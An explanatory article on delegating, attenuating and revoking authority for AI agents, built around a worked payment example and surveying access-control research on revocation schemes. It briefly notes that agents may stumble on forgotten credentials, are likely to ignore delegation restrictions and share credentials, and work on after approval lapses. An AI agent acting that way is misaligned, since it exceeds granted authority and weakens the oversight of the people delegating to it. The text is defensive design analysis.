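# Authority, Replacement and Revocation for Delegated AI Agents

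## Delegated authority and the records that carry it

Delegated authority is the power to act for another party within limits that party sets. A purchasing officer who signs for an employer has it, and so does a solicitor who sells a house for a client. Companies and individuals now also give it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out by calling tools such as a mail service, a database or a bank's payment interface. An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, which can do the same, so the agent that pays an invoice may be several steps removed from the person who wanted it paid.

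Access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource, has had delegation rules for decades. Engineers wrote most of them for employees, who log in and answer to a manager, or for services, which run the same code every time. Agents don't closely resemble either, but rules for them must still determine who may act at a given moment, who granted the permission, and when it ends.

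### Identity, ability, permission and representation

When an agent asks a bank to make a payment, four separate facts are relevant to the bank's answer: which agent is asking, what its tools enable it to do, what it is permitted to do, and for whom it is acting. In everyday use, the phrase "having access" doesn't distinguish between them.

Identity distinguishes one agent from another, and authentication proves that identity, usually with a secret key. Neither determines whether an agent may make a payment. An agent may also be able to do things it has no permission to do. For example, an agent with a mail tool can send the customer list to anybody, whether or not anyone has allowed it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey from November, uses "authority" to mean all the resources a principal (a person, organisation or agent) may reach and the effects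 it may produce. In the survey's terms, a permission covers one specific operation, and an approval is a person's explicit yes to a sensitive step. An agent with permission to read a document may therefore still have no right to send it to anyone.

Whom an agent is acting for matters when two people share one program. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, gives an old example known as the confused deputy. A compiling service runs under Bob's identity. Bob may write to a log file that holds billing records, while Alice may only read it. Alice asks the service to compile her program and write the output to the log file, and the service, using Bob's permission, overwrites the records. The service's identity and Bob's permission were both valid, but the check did not take into account that the request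 came from Alice.

South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, asks for proof that the agent software is genuine and proof that a known user meant to delegate these particular permissions to it. In practice, agents often act under the user's own login, so services cannot tell the agent from the user. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation and compare it to a nightclub member giving a friend her personal door code. The member cannot shut the friend out again without changing her own code, and the door's records do not show which of them came in. Bucci and colleagues count a transfer as delegation only if the giver can revoke it separately and its use can be traced to the receiver.

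A separate identity for the agent gives a grant, and later a revocation, something to refer to, but it does not establish who is responsible for damage. An agent that exists for a few seconds cannot be held responsible, and the same draft instead places responsibility on whoever set the task or supplied the model.

### Grants and the graph they form

A grant is a recorded act by which one principal gives another authority of a stated scope and duration. Its scope is the actions, resources, amounts and conditions it covers. Its expiry is the time at which it ends automatically. Revocation, which comes in several kinds, ends it earlier.

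Take a firm that owns a payment account. The firm is the root, the principal from which authority over the account first comes. It authorises two planner agents, A and B, to arrange for the payment of suppliers. Both planners delegate the paying of invoices to a shared agent, C. For one invoice, C delegates a single step, the sending of the transfer, to agent D, which another company runs. With some figures filled in, the firm has five grants on record:

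| Grant | From | To | Scope | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Firm | A | Pay suppliers, up to 500 units in total; may delegate | End of month |
| G2 | Firm | B | Pay suppliers, up to 500 units in total; may delegate | End of month |
| G3 | A | C | Pay invoices, up to 100 units in total; may delegate | End of week |
| G4 | B | C | Pay invoices, up to 100 units in total; may delegate | End of week |
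| G5 | C | D | Send one transfer of 40 units to one named supplier | In one hour |

A delegation graph shows these principals as points and the grants between them as arrows. Two arrows lead into C. An agent has support when an unbroken chain of valid grants runs from the root to it, and D has two such chains, one through A and one through B. The gateway is the component in front of the account that checks authority and then allows or refuses a transfer.

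Each grant in the table is narrower than the one above it in its chain. That is the rule of attenuation: a delegated grant may cover less than the grant it derives from, or the same, but never more. For the chain through A,

scope(G5) ⊆ scope(G3) ⊆ scope(G1),

where ⊆ means "lies within". A gateway need not trust every delegator to respect the rule. It can take the intersection of all the scopes in the chain and the earliest of the expiry times. If C wrote D a grant for 300 units, the chain would still carry no more than 100, and a grant from C dated to the end of the year would lapse with C's own at the end of the week.

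Attenuation limits authority along each chain of delegation, but it does not limit the total across chains. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent authorized to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before it buys, with the check and the reservation made in one indivisible step. The firm has a similar problem at C. G3 and G4 each grant C 100 units, but their wording does not specify whether C may spend 200 in total or whether two planners are each permitting it to draw on the same budget of 100.

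### Central checks and signed tokens

The gateway must get information about the five grants. It can query a central service that keeps the current table, or D can present proof in a token, which is a piece of data that states the grant and carries the issuer's digital signature. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the signature offline.

*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999), which explains the design of a system of signed permissions called the Simple Public Key Infrastructure, makes the classic case for having requesters present proof of their own authority. Its example is a firewall that guards a network of US military computers. If the firewall keeps a list of everyone who may pass, the list is enormous, and it needs a further list of who may edit it, since the Army should not decide on access for the Navy. Together, these lists reproduce the organisation chart of the Defense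 Department inside one device. With signed certificates, the firewall needs only one entry, for the Secretary of Defense's key. The Secretary delegates to subordinates, they delegate to theirs, and each person who asks for entry presents the chain of certificates.

One drawback of offline proof is that a token's contents stay fixed once a server has issued it, as Ibrahim and Li (2026) object in *Overlaying Governance*. Their example is OAuth, the web standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without handing over the password. They keep delegations as relations in a graph and evaluate the graph at every request, so a condition such as "only inside the company network" is checked against current circumstances. The gateway must then be able to reach an up-to-date copy of the graph, which is easier inside one firm than between the firm and D's employer.

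Opaque tokens are random strings that a server must look up to find out what they permit (Bucci et al.). The lookup is fast, and in one implementation it reads one table entry for each delegation in the chain. However, a holder who wants to pass on a narrower permission must first exchange the token at the server. With signed certificates, C could write G5 while the firm's servers were down, and the certificate would carry the whole chain with it, though checking a long chain of signatures takes more computation. Keyed hashes, another kind of cryptographic seal, take less computation than signatures. Mixed designs also exist.

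A genuine token can also misstate the grant behind it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system's policy file records both the summary and the recipient. The component that issues the credential then shortens all this to "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver the summary to Bob. They state the requirement this breaks as

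α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

Here P is the policy the user approved, M(P) is the credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) is every effect those controls would allow. α translates those effects into the policy's vocabulary, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The controls may be stricter than the policy but not looser, though stricter controls block some useful work. Even a token that accurately reflects the policy omits some information. For example, C's token for 100 units looks the same after C has spent them.

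### Why agents strain the older rules

Whoever writes an agent's grant must do so before anyone knows what the agent will need, because it receives a goal and works out the steps as it goes. By contrast, an employee's manager knows roughly what the job involves, and a service's programmer knows exactly which calls the code makes. Zhou and Zhang add that the permissions a task requires depend on the plan. An agent preparing a report might process approved records locally, or it might pull a wider set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan could be essential to that plan but unnecessary for the report. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for a plan π whose required permissions A(π) lie within the current grant G, and request a wider grant only if it finds none.

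Delegation adds to the difficulty. South warned in October 2025 that agents were creating chains of sub-agents with no clear way to narrow scope. South also warned that no popular protocol supported an agent shared by several users with different permissions, and C is in that position.

People could in principle approve each step, but agents work so fast that the prompts would be frequent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US standards agency, compares the likely result to a known attack on logins, in which criminals send a user so many confirmation prompts that the user finally taps "allow". An agent that often asks for approval trains its user in the same habit. The post also warns that agents try many routes to a goal and may find forgotten credentials along the way.

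Work can also outlast the session that started it, and closing the window where the user typed the request does not stop it. A long task may need new access tokens after the first ones expire. A sub-agent can continue working after its parent agent has changed the plan, and a message can still be in a queue when its approval expires.

Standards bodies have begun to respond. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed in February that NIST run a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The proposal received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The August post drew on those comments, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. Fisher and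 Galluzzo argue that most of the problems are old: people lend agents their passwords, developers give them long-lived keys that work for anyone who holds them, and permissions are too broad. They recommend giving each agent its own identity, bound to its operator's, with short-lived and narrow credentials, and say businesses can do much of this with existing standards. Consumer services are harder, because a company may be unable to tell a customer from the customer's agent.

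That advice would improve every row of the firm's table, but it would not settle how much C may spend under two grants at once. Zhou and Zhang see the open problems in cases like this, where several agents share a limit or a grant changes while work is in progress. Agent D raises another gap. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of the February proposal, the NIST project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, although later rounds may.

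### Should a grant be able to forbid delegation?

Karp (2026), in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, argues that bans on delegation make systems less secure. Alan Karp has worked on delegation for decades and edits the draft by Bucci and colleagues. A cautious firm might want such a ban and could impose it by removing the words "may delegate" from G3 and G4. C would then have to send its own transfers, and D would have no role.

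Karp argues that people work around a ban on delegation. Suppose a user may query and update a database but may not delegate, and wants to run a query with a program they do not fully trust. It would be safest to give the program permission only for queries, but the ban prevents this. The user is then tempted to share the full credential, which also lets the program make updates in the user's name. If the system prevents credential sharing, the user can still forward the program's requests as their own. In both cases, the record shows only the user and omits the program. Limits on the depth of delegation have a further fault in Karp's view, because whoever sets them must know how a business partner works internally. For example, a limit of three steps works until the partner adds a countersignature to its process, which exceeds the limit and breaks the service.

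In the firm's case, C would lend its credential to D. D would then have authority for 100 or 200 units instead of 40, and the firm could not revoke D's authority without also revoking C's.

Karp would replace the ban with a request that people not delegate, or delegate only under a stated policy, and that they give a reason for any exception. The system would log the exceptions so that the policy's writers could learn where the policy does not fit. Karp supports the argument with his years of consulting and gives no figures for how often bans lead to shared credentials. Fisher and Galluzzo report that lending credentials to agents has quickly become common, but they attribute it to convenience and do not mention bans.

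The designers of SPKI had the same dispute in the 1990s and decided it the other way. Ellison records that one camp wanted no control over delegation, another wanted a yes-or-no switch, and a third wanted a number for the permitted depth. The group dropped the number, which was the original design, because nobody could predict the right depth (a traveller might need one more level just to give a laptop a temporary key) and because limiting depth does not limit width. The camp for no control made Karp's point about lent keys and forwarded requests, and the group granted that it had "logical appeal" but still chose the switch. Their example was the US Commerce Department, which might let manufacturers with which it had a direct legal agreement, and only those, declare encryption software fit for export. A manufacturer that passed the permission on would defeat the purpose of the agreement,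 even if it narrowed the scope. The group also assumed that holders would value their keys too much to lend them, or would keep them in hardware that prevents copying.

Applying that assumption to agents changes the argument in both directions. Karp's polite request relies on the observation that most people want to follow a policy unless it stops them from doing their jobs. Bucci and colleagues concede that agents are likely to ignore restrictions on delegation and more likely than people to share credentials, since the threat of punishment has little effect on them. If so, a request will restrain an agent even less than a ban. However, an operator can prevent an agent from ever holding credentials, which is hard to do with an employee. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system in which a separate custodian holds the credentials and executes only the operation that the user approved. C then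 has no credentials to lend. It could still forward D's requests, but only those that match an approved operation.

So a ban on delegation seems defensible for an authority like the Commerce Department's, provided the operator also prevents credentials from being lent. Karp's database case is still a problem for such a ban. The operator may want to forbid C from delegating to other companies while letting it give narrower permissions to its own helper programs, but a gateway that sees only keys cannot tell a helper's key from D's. SPKI's designers faced the same problem. They gave up on stopping delegators from using the permissions they pass on because a delegator can always create a second key and delegate to itself.

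## Revocation: what one withdrawal removes

Suppose planner A revokes G3, the grant that lets the shared agent C pay invoices on its behalf. That alone does not decide whether D may still send its transfer, whether C may keep paying under B's grant, or whether a new grant would restore everything the revocation removed. Access-control researchers call a rule that decides these questions a revocation scheme, and systems differ in the schemes they follow. On the web, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, 2013) specifies that a revocation request cancels one token and, "if applicable", others based on the same grant.

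In *Revocations*, Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001) classified the revocation schemes already used in database systems according to three choices, which they named propagation, dominance and resilience. Most later work on revocation starts from their classification, including work that found faults in it.

### Three choices and eight schemes

Propagation determines whether a revocation also affects grants that the target has made to others. A global revocation cascades to them, while a local one affects only the target. Suppose B is absent and C depends on A alone. If A revokes G3 globally, G5 is revoked too and D cannot send its transfer. If A revokes G3 locally, C loses its permission but D keeps its own. Since D still needs an unbroken chain to the root, the system replaces G5 with a grant from A to D on the same terms, which makes A the direct grantor of an agent it may know nothing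 about.

Dominance determines whether a revocation affects other principals' grants to the same target. A weak revocation leaves those grants in place. A strong one also removes any whose grantor depends on the revoker, that is, where every chain from the root to the grantor passes through the revoker. With B back in the example, even a strong revocation of C by A leaves G4 in place, because B gets its authority directly from the firm. A strong revocation by the firm would remove both G3 and G4, since every chain starts at the root.

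Resilience determines whether a later grant can undo the revocation. If the system only deletes the old grant, anyone with the right to do so can issue a new one. A negative authorisation prevents this by recording a ban that switches off the target's permission and overrides new grants until someone withdraws the ban. *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum, 2019) also describes using bans to suspend permissions temporarily. The old grants stay on record, so lifting the ban restores them.

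Two options on each of three choices make eight schemes. A small change to the firm's grants separates them. Let G3 and G4 allow C to pay but not to delegate, and let the firm give C a direct grant, G6, that allows both. G5 then rests on G6 alone. If the firm now deletes G6, the outcome depends on the other two choices:

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | C can pay but not delegate; D keeps its transfer, now under a grant from the firm | C can pay but not delegate; D loses its transfer |
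| Strong | C loses everything; D keeps its transfer, now under a grant from the firm | C and D both lose everything |

*Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) lists the steps. In the weak local case, the system deletes G6, detects that C can no longer delegate, deletes G5, and issues D a replacement from the firm. In the strong local case, the system also deletes every grant to C from a grantor that depends on the firm. In the global cases, the system issues no replacement and continues deleting grants down the chain.

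The other four schemes use a ban where these use a deletion. C and D have the same rights at first either way. But if B writes C a new grant the next day, C can pay again after a strong deletion but not after a strong ban. To lift a ban, the system must also remove any replacement grants it wrote when the ban began.

Hagström and colleagues did not specify whether a permission or a ban takes precedence when C has both. If permissions take precedence, a ban is no longer resilient and is only a temporary stop. If bans take precedence, any ban on C overrides permissions from every grantor, so weak and strong bans have the same effect. Neither rule gives all eight schemes their intended meanings.

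### Where the definitions go wrong

Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* (2017), found cases in which the outcome depends on accidental timing. In one, recast here with the firm's agents, the firm has authorised A and C directly. A is about to delegate to C as well, while the firm prepares a strong global deletion against A. If the firm deletes first, C keeps its grant from the firm. If A delegates first, C loses that grant too, although it never passed through A. Strong and weak revocations of A should differ only in how they treat other principals' grants to A. There are no such grants here, so the two should have the same effect, yet a weak revocation would have left C's grant from the firm in place.

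This result depends on how the cascade is worded. In the steps that Cramer and colleagues published in 2014, the cascade removes other grants only from a principal that has already lost its right to delegate. C still has that right because the firm's grant is intact.

In the other timing case, the chain runs from the firm through A and C to D, and A plans to delete G3 while the firm plans a strong local ban on C. If the firm acts first, the system writes D a replacement grant from the firm, and D keeps its permission after A deletes G3. If A acts first, D loses its permission before the ban can preserve it. The first outcome conflicts with the intention of Hagström and colleagues that a deleted grant leave no trace. Such close timing may be rare among employees, but agents that make and withdraw grants within seconds would often produce it, and network delay could then determine who may pay.

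A deletion can also remain in effect after the revoker loses the right to revoke. Suppose the firm gives a monitoring agent, M, the right to make strong revocations, and M deletes C's grant. The firm later finds M unreliable and takes that right away. C still has no permission and must wait for a new grant, because the deletion left nothing to restore. If M had used a ban instead, the ban could have lapsed when M lost the right. Hagström and colleagues ruled out such a lapse because they did not want a revocation to leave anyone with more permissions than before. Cramer and Casini allow it only in this situation, where the firm revokes the right to revoke.

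Their remaining objection is that a weak resilient revocation contradicts itself, because "weak" means that it leaves other grantors' permissions alone and "resilient" means that it overrides permissions those grantors issue later. Hagström and colleagues wanted weak bans for temporary stops, but *Non-Monotonic Logics for Access Control* (Ambrossio, 2017) gets the same effect with a deletion whose effects can be reversed. When A deletes G3, the system keeps G5 on record but inactive, and G5 works again if A reissues G3. Under the original rules, the cascade erased G5, so reissuing G3 did not restore it.

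### Three levels of dominance

Cramer and Casini make the conflict rule part of the revocation, a change they take from *A Logic of Trust for Reasoning about Delegation and Revocation* (Cramer, Ambrossio and van Hertum, 2015). A weak revocation removes only the revoker's own grant. A predecessor-takes-precedence revocation ("predecessor revocation" for short) also overrides grantors whose authority depends on the revoker, which is what "strong" used to mean. A strong revocation now overrides every grantor, dependent or not.

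A predecessor revocation of C by A leaves G4 in force, while a strong one cancels it even though B does not answer to A. Strong revocation is powerful, and the framework makes it a separate permission, which the firm might give to a security team but not to its planners. Predecessor and strong revocations work through bans and can be resilient or non-resilient, while a weak revocation is always a deletion. This gives five combinations, or ten when counting local and global versions of each.

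Predecessor bans need careful definition when there are several. Suppose A and B each ban D, while C's grant to D stays on record. Each planner means to keep D from acting under authority that came through it, and all of D's authority came through A or B. But under the older definitions, A's ban cancels C's grant only if C depends on A, and C also has support through B. B's ban fails because C has support through A, so D may still pay. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* (2016), found this problem in both the 2001 framework and its later formalisation by Aucher, Barker and colleagues, in *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes*.

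Under the safe rule, D has access only if some chain of grants v₀, …, vₙ runs from the root v₀ to D and no vᵢ in it has banned any later vⱼ. Both of D's chains fail. The older check takes time proportional to the square of the number of principals, but the safe one is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large input. A search cannot simply extend a chain step by step, because a principal chosen early may have banned one that the chain needs later.

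Cramer and colleagues offer two ways to limit the computation. One caps the length of chains at m, so that the computation for n principals grows no faster than nᵐ. This is the kind of depth limit that Karp opposes and SPKI's designers dropped. The other arranges all principals in a tree, where each takes grants only from its direct superior but anyone higher up may ban it. C would not fit in such a tree because it takes grants from two planners. The amount of computation doesn't matter for a firm with five grants, but it could for a gateway that serves thousands of short-lived agents. Cramer and Casini's framework applies the same test to chains and has the same worst case.

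### Matching the scheme to the reason

The usual example in this literature compares an employee who changes jobs with one who has abused a permission. The first employee's past delegations were sound and should remain, while the second's are suspect and should be revoked. If A is only moving C to other work, a weak local deletion fits because it lets D finish its transfer, leaves B's grant untouched, and allows A to bring C back later. If the firm no longer trusts C, it needs a global revocation that removes A's and B's grants to C and the delegations C made.

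Ambrossio works through four less tidy cases, here with C as the target:

| Reason for revoking | Grants C has made | New grants to C from others | Scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| C leaked information | Fall | Blocked | Global, resilient |
| C is leaving for a rival but has misused nothing | Stand | Blocked | Local, resilient |
| A rumour says C took a bribe | Fall | Allowed | Global, non-resilient |
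| The grantor no longer remembers who C is | Fall unless C has other support | Allowed | Weak global deletion |

In the first three cases, the revoker makes a predecessor revocation, and also makes a strong revocation if it has the right to. The departure case shows why propagation and resilience have to be separate choices, because the revoker trusts C's past decisions but distrusts its future ones.

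In Ambrossio's version of the rumour case, the revoker tells the other grantors about the rumour and trusts them to restore the permission only if they know it is false. But a planner agent that needs an invoice paid by noon may just issue C a new grant. Where agents can grant permissions automatically, a resilient ban seems the better default even for an unconfirmed suspicion, with a person deciding when to lift it.

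Each of these schemes cascades revocation to every delegation the target made or to none. A firm that knows C was sound until Tuesday would rather keep the grants C made on Monday and cancel those it made on Wednesday. A 2011 scheme by Aucher and colleagues, designed for systems of many autonomous agents, comes closest to this. It takes into account the revoker's trust in each agent further down the chain, so an agent that C authorised can keep its permission if the revoker trusts it independently. However, the scheme does not consider when each grant was made.

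### Four tests for a revocation framework

Fixing one bad case at a time may leave others undiscovered, so Cramer and Casini borrow a method from voting theory. They state properties, called postulates, that any acceptable framework should have, and check each framework against them. They write Π for a history of grants and revocations in the order they happened, and F(Π) for the set of principals with access at the end of it. They use ⊕ to add further acts to a history.

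*Locality* requires that a local revocation of j change nobody's access except j's:

F(Π ⊕ ⟨local revocation of j⟩) ∪ {j} = F(Π) ∪ {j}.

*Resilience Indifference* requires that a revocation have the same immediate effect whether or not it is resilient, since resilience matters only once a later grant arrives. If r_N and r_R are the non-resilient and resilient versions of one revocation,

F(Π ⊕ ⟨r_N⟩) = F(Π ⊕ ⟨r_R⟩).

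*Access from Revocation* requires that a revocation never give anyone new access:

F(Π ⊕ ⟨a⟩) ⊆ F(Π).

The exception is a revocation a that removes the right to make strong revocations, as when the firm stripped M of it.

*Timing Indifference* requires that two neighbouring acts be interchangeable unless there is a reason for their order to matter:

F(Π₁ ⊕ ⟨a₁, a₂⟩ ⊕ Π₂) = F(Π₁ ⊕ ⟨a₂, a₁⟩ ⊕ Π₂).

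The order of a revocation can matter for two reasons. A local revocation of C leaves in place the grants C has already made, so its order relative to C's own acts matters. A non-resilient revocation of C can be overridden by later grants, so its order relative to other acts aimed at C matters. Swapping the order of two grants never changes the result.

The 2001 framework passes the first three tests if permissions override bans, and fails Timing Indifference because of cases like those above. If bans override permissions, it also fails Resilience Indifference. Suppose M has banned C and the firm then revokes M's right to ban. If the firm deletes that right, M's ban disappears and C regains access. If the firm bans M instead, M's ban on C stays, because nothing in this framework can switch off a ban. The 2015 framework fails only Timing Indifference, and only for local revocations.

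Cramer and Casini's three-stage construction passes all four tests. The base stage handles global revocations. It records predecessor and strong bans alongside the grants, so that the system recalculates which of them are in force. The second stage adds shields, which allow for non-resilient bans. When B grants C a permission after such a ban, the system records that the new grant is shielded from it. A shield stores only the information about order that the system needs, whereas the 2015 framework time-stamped everything.

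The last stage adds bridges for local revocations. When the firm locally revokes C, the system creates a stand-in for C that cannot act but has copies of the grants leading into and out of C. D's support now depends on the stand-in, which still depends on A's grant. The system also applies later grants and global revocations of C to the stand-in. A's deletion of G3 therefore cuts D off whether it happens before or after the local revocation. The older method tied D directly to the firm, so A could no longer cut D off.

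Bridges carry bans as well as grants, so a local revocation of M's right keeps M's bans in force, while a global one lets them lapse. Local revocation therefore helps when the firm retires M for ordinary reasons.

Passing the tests does not make this framework the only correct one. Cramer and Casini chose postulates simple enough to judge at a glance, and they say these do not capture everything people expect of a revocation. The 2015 paper aimed for a complete account, using a special logic of trust, but its framework failed one of the tests.

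### Revoking a right and denying one

A revocation takes away a right that its target already has. A denial can come before the target has any right, and it stops others from granting one. A negative authorisation can do either. If A bans D after C has written G5, the ban is a revocation, but if A bans D before C writes G5, the ban is a denial and G5 has no effect when written.

Denials change what a gateway needs to know. Ambrossio describes a professor who gives a doctoral student access to a resource unless the supervising postdoc objects:

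¬(Postdoc **says** ¬access(Student, r)) ⇒ access(Student, r).

The student has access only because nobody has made a statement that would remove it. Most access-control logics cannot express this condition, because adding a statement never invalidates a conclusion that follows from the others. Signed tokens have a similar weakness. D can present a chain of signatures that proves every grant behind its request, but it cannot prove that nobody has banned D since. The gateway has to check for a ban elsewhere, which loses part of the advantage of offline proof.

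A denial also has to specify what it bans, such as a key or an operator. If A bans D's key, the company that runs D can start the same program under another key, and C may give that key a grant in good faith. For agents from outside the firm, a ban on the operator would be harder to evade.

### What carries over to AI agents

The three choices apply to agents with little change, and vendors make them in current products, sometimes without using these terms. Ditto sells software for synchronising data between devices, and its documentation includes a sample revocation request with "Employee offboarded" as the reason. This revocation is non-resilient. If the customer's own login service still approves the employee's identity, the device obtains a fresh certificate that the revocation does not match, and regains access. A departing employee is close to Ambrossio's second case, which calls for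 a resilient scheme, so the customer also has to block the identity at the login service.

The terms "global" and "local" can be misleading. Clawdentity's *Revocation Model*, from a small project that issues identities to agents, also uses them, but there "global" means that every receiving gateway will reject the agent's token, and "local" means that one gateway stops trusting it. Neither term refers to the grants that the agent has made to others.

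Revocation in Clawdentity can also be delayed, which the formal models do not allow for. A gateway begins to reject a revoked token only when it refreshes its copy of the revocation list, and the operator decides whether a gateway with an outdated copy should accept or refuse requests. The models place every act in a single ordered history, and access changes the instant a revocation is added to it. Timing Indifference makes the order of many acts irrelevant once they are known everywhere, but it does not help a gateway that has not yet received a revocation.

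The models also represent a permission only as something a principal has or lacks. If A revokes G3 after C has spent 60 units, they provide no way to decide whether those units came out of A's 100 or B's, so they can't determine how much C may still spend. They omit time limits too, which Aucher and colleagues left to future work.

Finally, F(Π) is a set of principals and does not record actions they have already started. If the firm makes a strong global revocation of C a second after D sends its 40-unit transfer to the bank, D has no authority left under G5, but the models do not determine whether the bank should complete the payment.

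## Authority that comes from more than one source

If A revokes G3 and B does nothing, C still has a grant from B. Whether C may keep paying invoices depends on how the firm meant the two grants to combine, which their wording doesn't make clear.

### One grant, all of them, or a threshold

Under the single-support rule, C keeps its authority as long as at least one chain of valid grants still supports it. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, worked out this rule for System R, an IBM research database whose users could share their tables and let others share them further. They required that revoking a grant leave the permission records as they would be if nobody had ever made that grant. Databases still follow the rule. The *REVOKE* manual page for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, gives almost the same example as the firm's.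 If A and B have both granted C the same privilege, A can revoke only its own grant, and C still has the privilege.

Each agent's permission must trace back to the root through a chain of grants. Suppose C delegates a permission to D, and D grants it back to C. After A and B have both withdrawn their grants, C and D still hold grants from each other. A system that only checked whether C had another grant would let the two agents authorise each other indefinitely. Griffiths and Wade saw this problem among human users and traced every chain back to the creator of the table.

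A chain can also bypass the revoked grant but still pass through the revoker. If A has authorised a helper agent, and the helper has authorised C, then revoking G3 leaves the chain from the firm through A and the helper to C. C keeps its authority under the formal definition in Griffiths and Wade, although their informal description requires a path that bypasses the revoker. To cut off every route to C that it controls, A would need what Cramer and Casini call a predecessor revocation.

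The all-grantor rule is stricter. C may act only while both planners' grants stand, so A's withdrawal stops C and D at once. This suits a payment that needs two signatures. A threshold rule covers the cases in between. If the firm names m possible grantors for C, and s(C) of them have authority themselves and currently grant it to C, then

C may act when s(C) ≥ k.

Setting k = 1 gives the single-support rule, and setting k = m gives the all-grantor rule. With three planners and k = 2, C keeps running after one planner withdraws and stops when a second does.

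The firm should name the m grantors in advance. If it required the consent of everyone who had ever granted C authority, a third planner could stop C from paying anyone's invoices by giving C a grant it didn't need and then withdrawing it. A planner that could create a second identity could also count twice towards the threshold.

Ibrahim and Li include threshold approval, which they call "group delegation", among their types of delegation for AI agents. A trusted component checks that enough principals have approved before it adds the delegation to the graph. Unless the check is repeated, the delegation will remain even if an approver later withdraws, because the graph contains it only as one ordinary arrow. A system that uses thresholds therefore needs to record the individual approvals and recount them after each withdrawal.

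### Which agents lose authority

The firm's planners each arrange payments independently, so the single-support rule fits them. For cases like theirs, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact formula for the effect of a revocation. VERA, short for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, is a design for revocation requests and the signed evidence that goes with them. Let G be the delegation graph, R the set of revoked grants, and reach(G) the set of agents that some chain connects to a root. The agents that lose authority are

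T(R, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R),

where the backslash means "without". These are the agents a root could reach before the revocation and cannot reach afterwards. An agent belongs to the set exactly when every chain from a root to it used a revoked grant. To compute the set, a program traverses the graph twice, once with the revoked grants and once without them, in time proportional to the graph's size.

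In the running example, reach(G) is {A, B, C, D}. Without G3, the firm still reaches A and B directly, C through B, and D through C. The two sets are the same, so T({G3}, G) is empty and A's withdrawal removes nobody.

A cascade down the tree instead starts at C, the recipient of the revoked grant, and removes C and everything below it, including D. Agents lose authority they should keep, which Liu and colleagues call over-revocation. Here, B's invoices go unpaid because A changed its plans. The method is exact when every agent has one grantor. At least one current proposal for agent credentials, the Agent Passport System, assumes this and records a single parent for each agent.

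Under-revocation is the opposite error, in which agents keep authority they should lose. Suppose B had never granted C anything. The only chain would run from the firm through A and C to D, and revoking G3 should remove both C and D. But another company runs D, so a cascade confined to the firm's own registry removes only C. If the gateway refuses only the agents that the cascade removed, D can still send its transfer. Many existing tools have this limit. An OAuth server, for example, revokes the tokens it issued but has no list of what another company's agents derived from them.

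The formula applies to one permission at a time. In an example from Griffiths and Wade, A lets a user read, insert and update rows in a table, while B lets the same user read and update them. When A withdraws the insert and update permissions, the user can no longer insert but can still update under B's grant. Similarly, if G4 had excluded foreign suppliers, A's withdrawal would end only C's payments to foreign suppliers.

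The order of grants also doesn't affect the formula's result, whereas it can affect System R's. Suppose A authorises C at nine o'clock, C delegates to D at ten, and B authorises C at eleven. If A then withdraws, VERA's formula leaves D in place because a chain runs through B. System R compares timestamps and removes D's grant, since without A's grant C would have had nothing to delegate at ten. C keeps its permission in both systems. System R fails Cramer and Casini's test of Timing Indifference, because swapping the order of two grants changes the result. Its result still makes some sense, because C could only have been acting for A when it chose D.

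### Revocations that arrive together

Suppose A and B both withdraw from C at the same moment, and the firm's revocation service works out the effect of each request separately. It finds that

T({G3}, G) = ∅ and T({G4}, G) = ∅,

because each planner's grant is enough to support C when the other's is gone. Adding the two results together still gives nobody. With both grants removed, however, the firm reaches only A and B, so

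T({G3, G4}, G) = {C, D}.

This small graph proves that a system cannot always find the effect of a joint revocation by combining the effects of its parts, even when it computes each part correctly.

The mistake happens when the service checks both requests against the same old graph. If the service removes G3 and updates the graph before it handles G4, C and D lose their authority. Two copies of the service that each handle one request could miss this. Liu and colleagues want revocation interfaces to accept a set of grants and compute the result once. They expect the problem when an operator closes a project, rolls back a policy, or responds to a stolen key. After a key theft, an agent that wrongly keeps its authority could do real damage.

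They also measured how often the shortcut fails. In 200 random graphs of 80 agents, they tested 39,991 sets of two to four grants leading into shared agents. Combining the single results missed at least one agent in an average of 21.25% of the sets per graph, and missed as many as five agents in one set. These figures don't estimate how often companies would meet the problem, since the graphs were artificial and the sets all targeted shared agents. In one of their more realistic cases, a service account had two sources of permission. Removing both should have cut off three members of the graph, but the combined single results included none of them.

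### Replaying agent workflows

Liu and colleagues tested whether these errors occur in agent software by running workflows in LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents and tools into larger programs. They ran seven fixed workflows and 18 customer-support cases 20 times each. They extracted 2,000 delegations from the 500 runs, each with a caller, a recipient, a permission and a signature. In 13 of the 25 workflows and cases, at least one agent had more than one grantor, and in eight an agent was shared across organisational boundaries.

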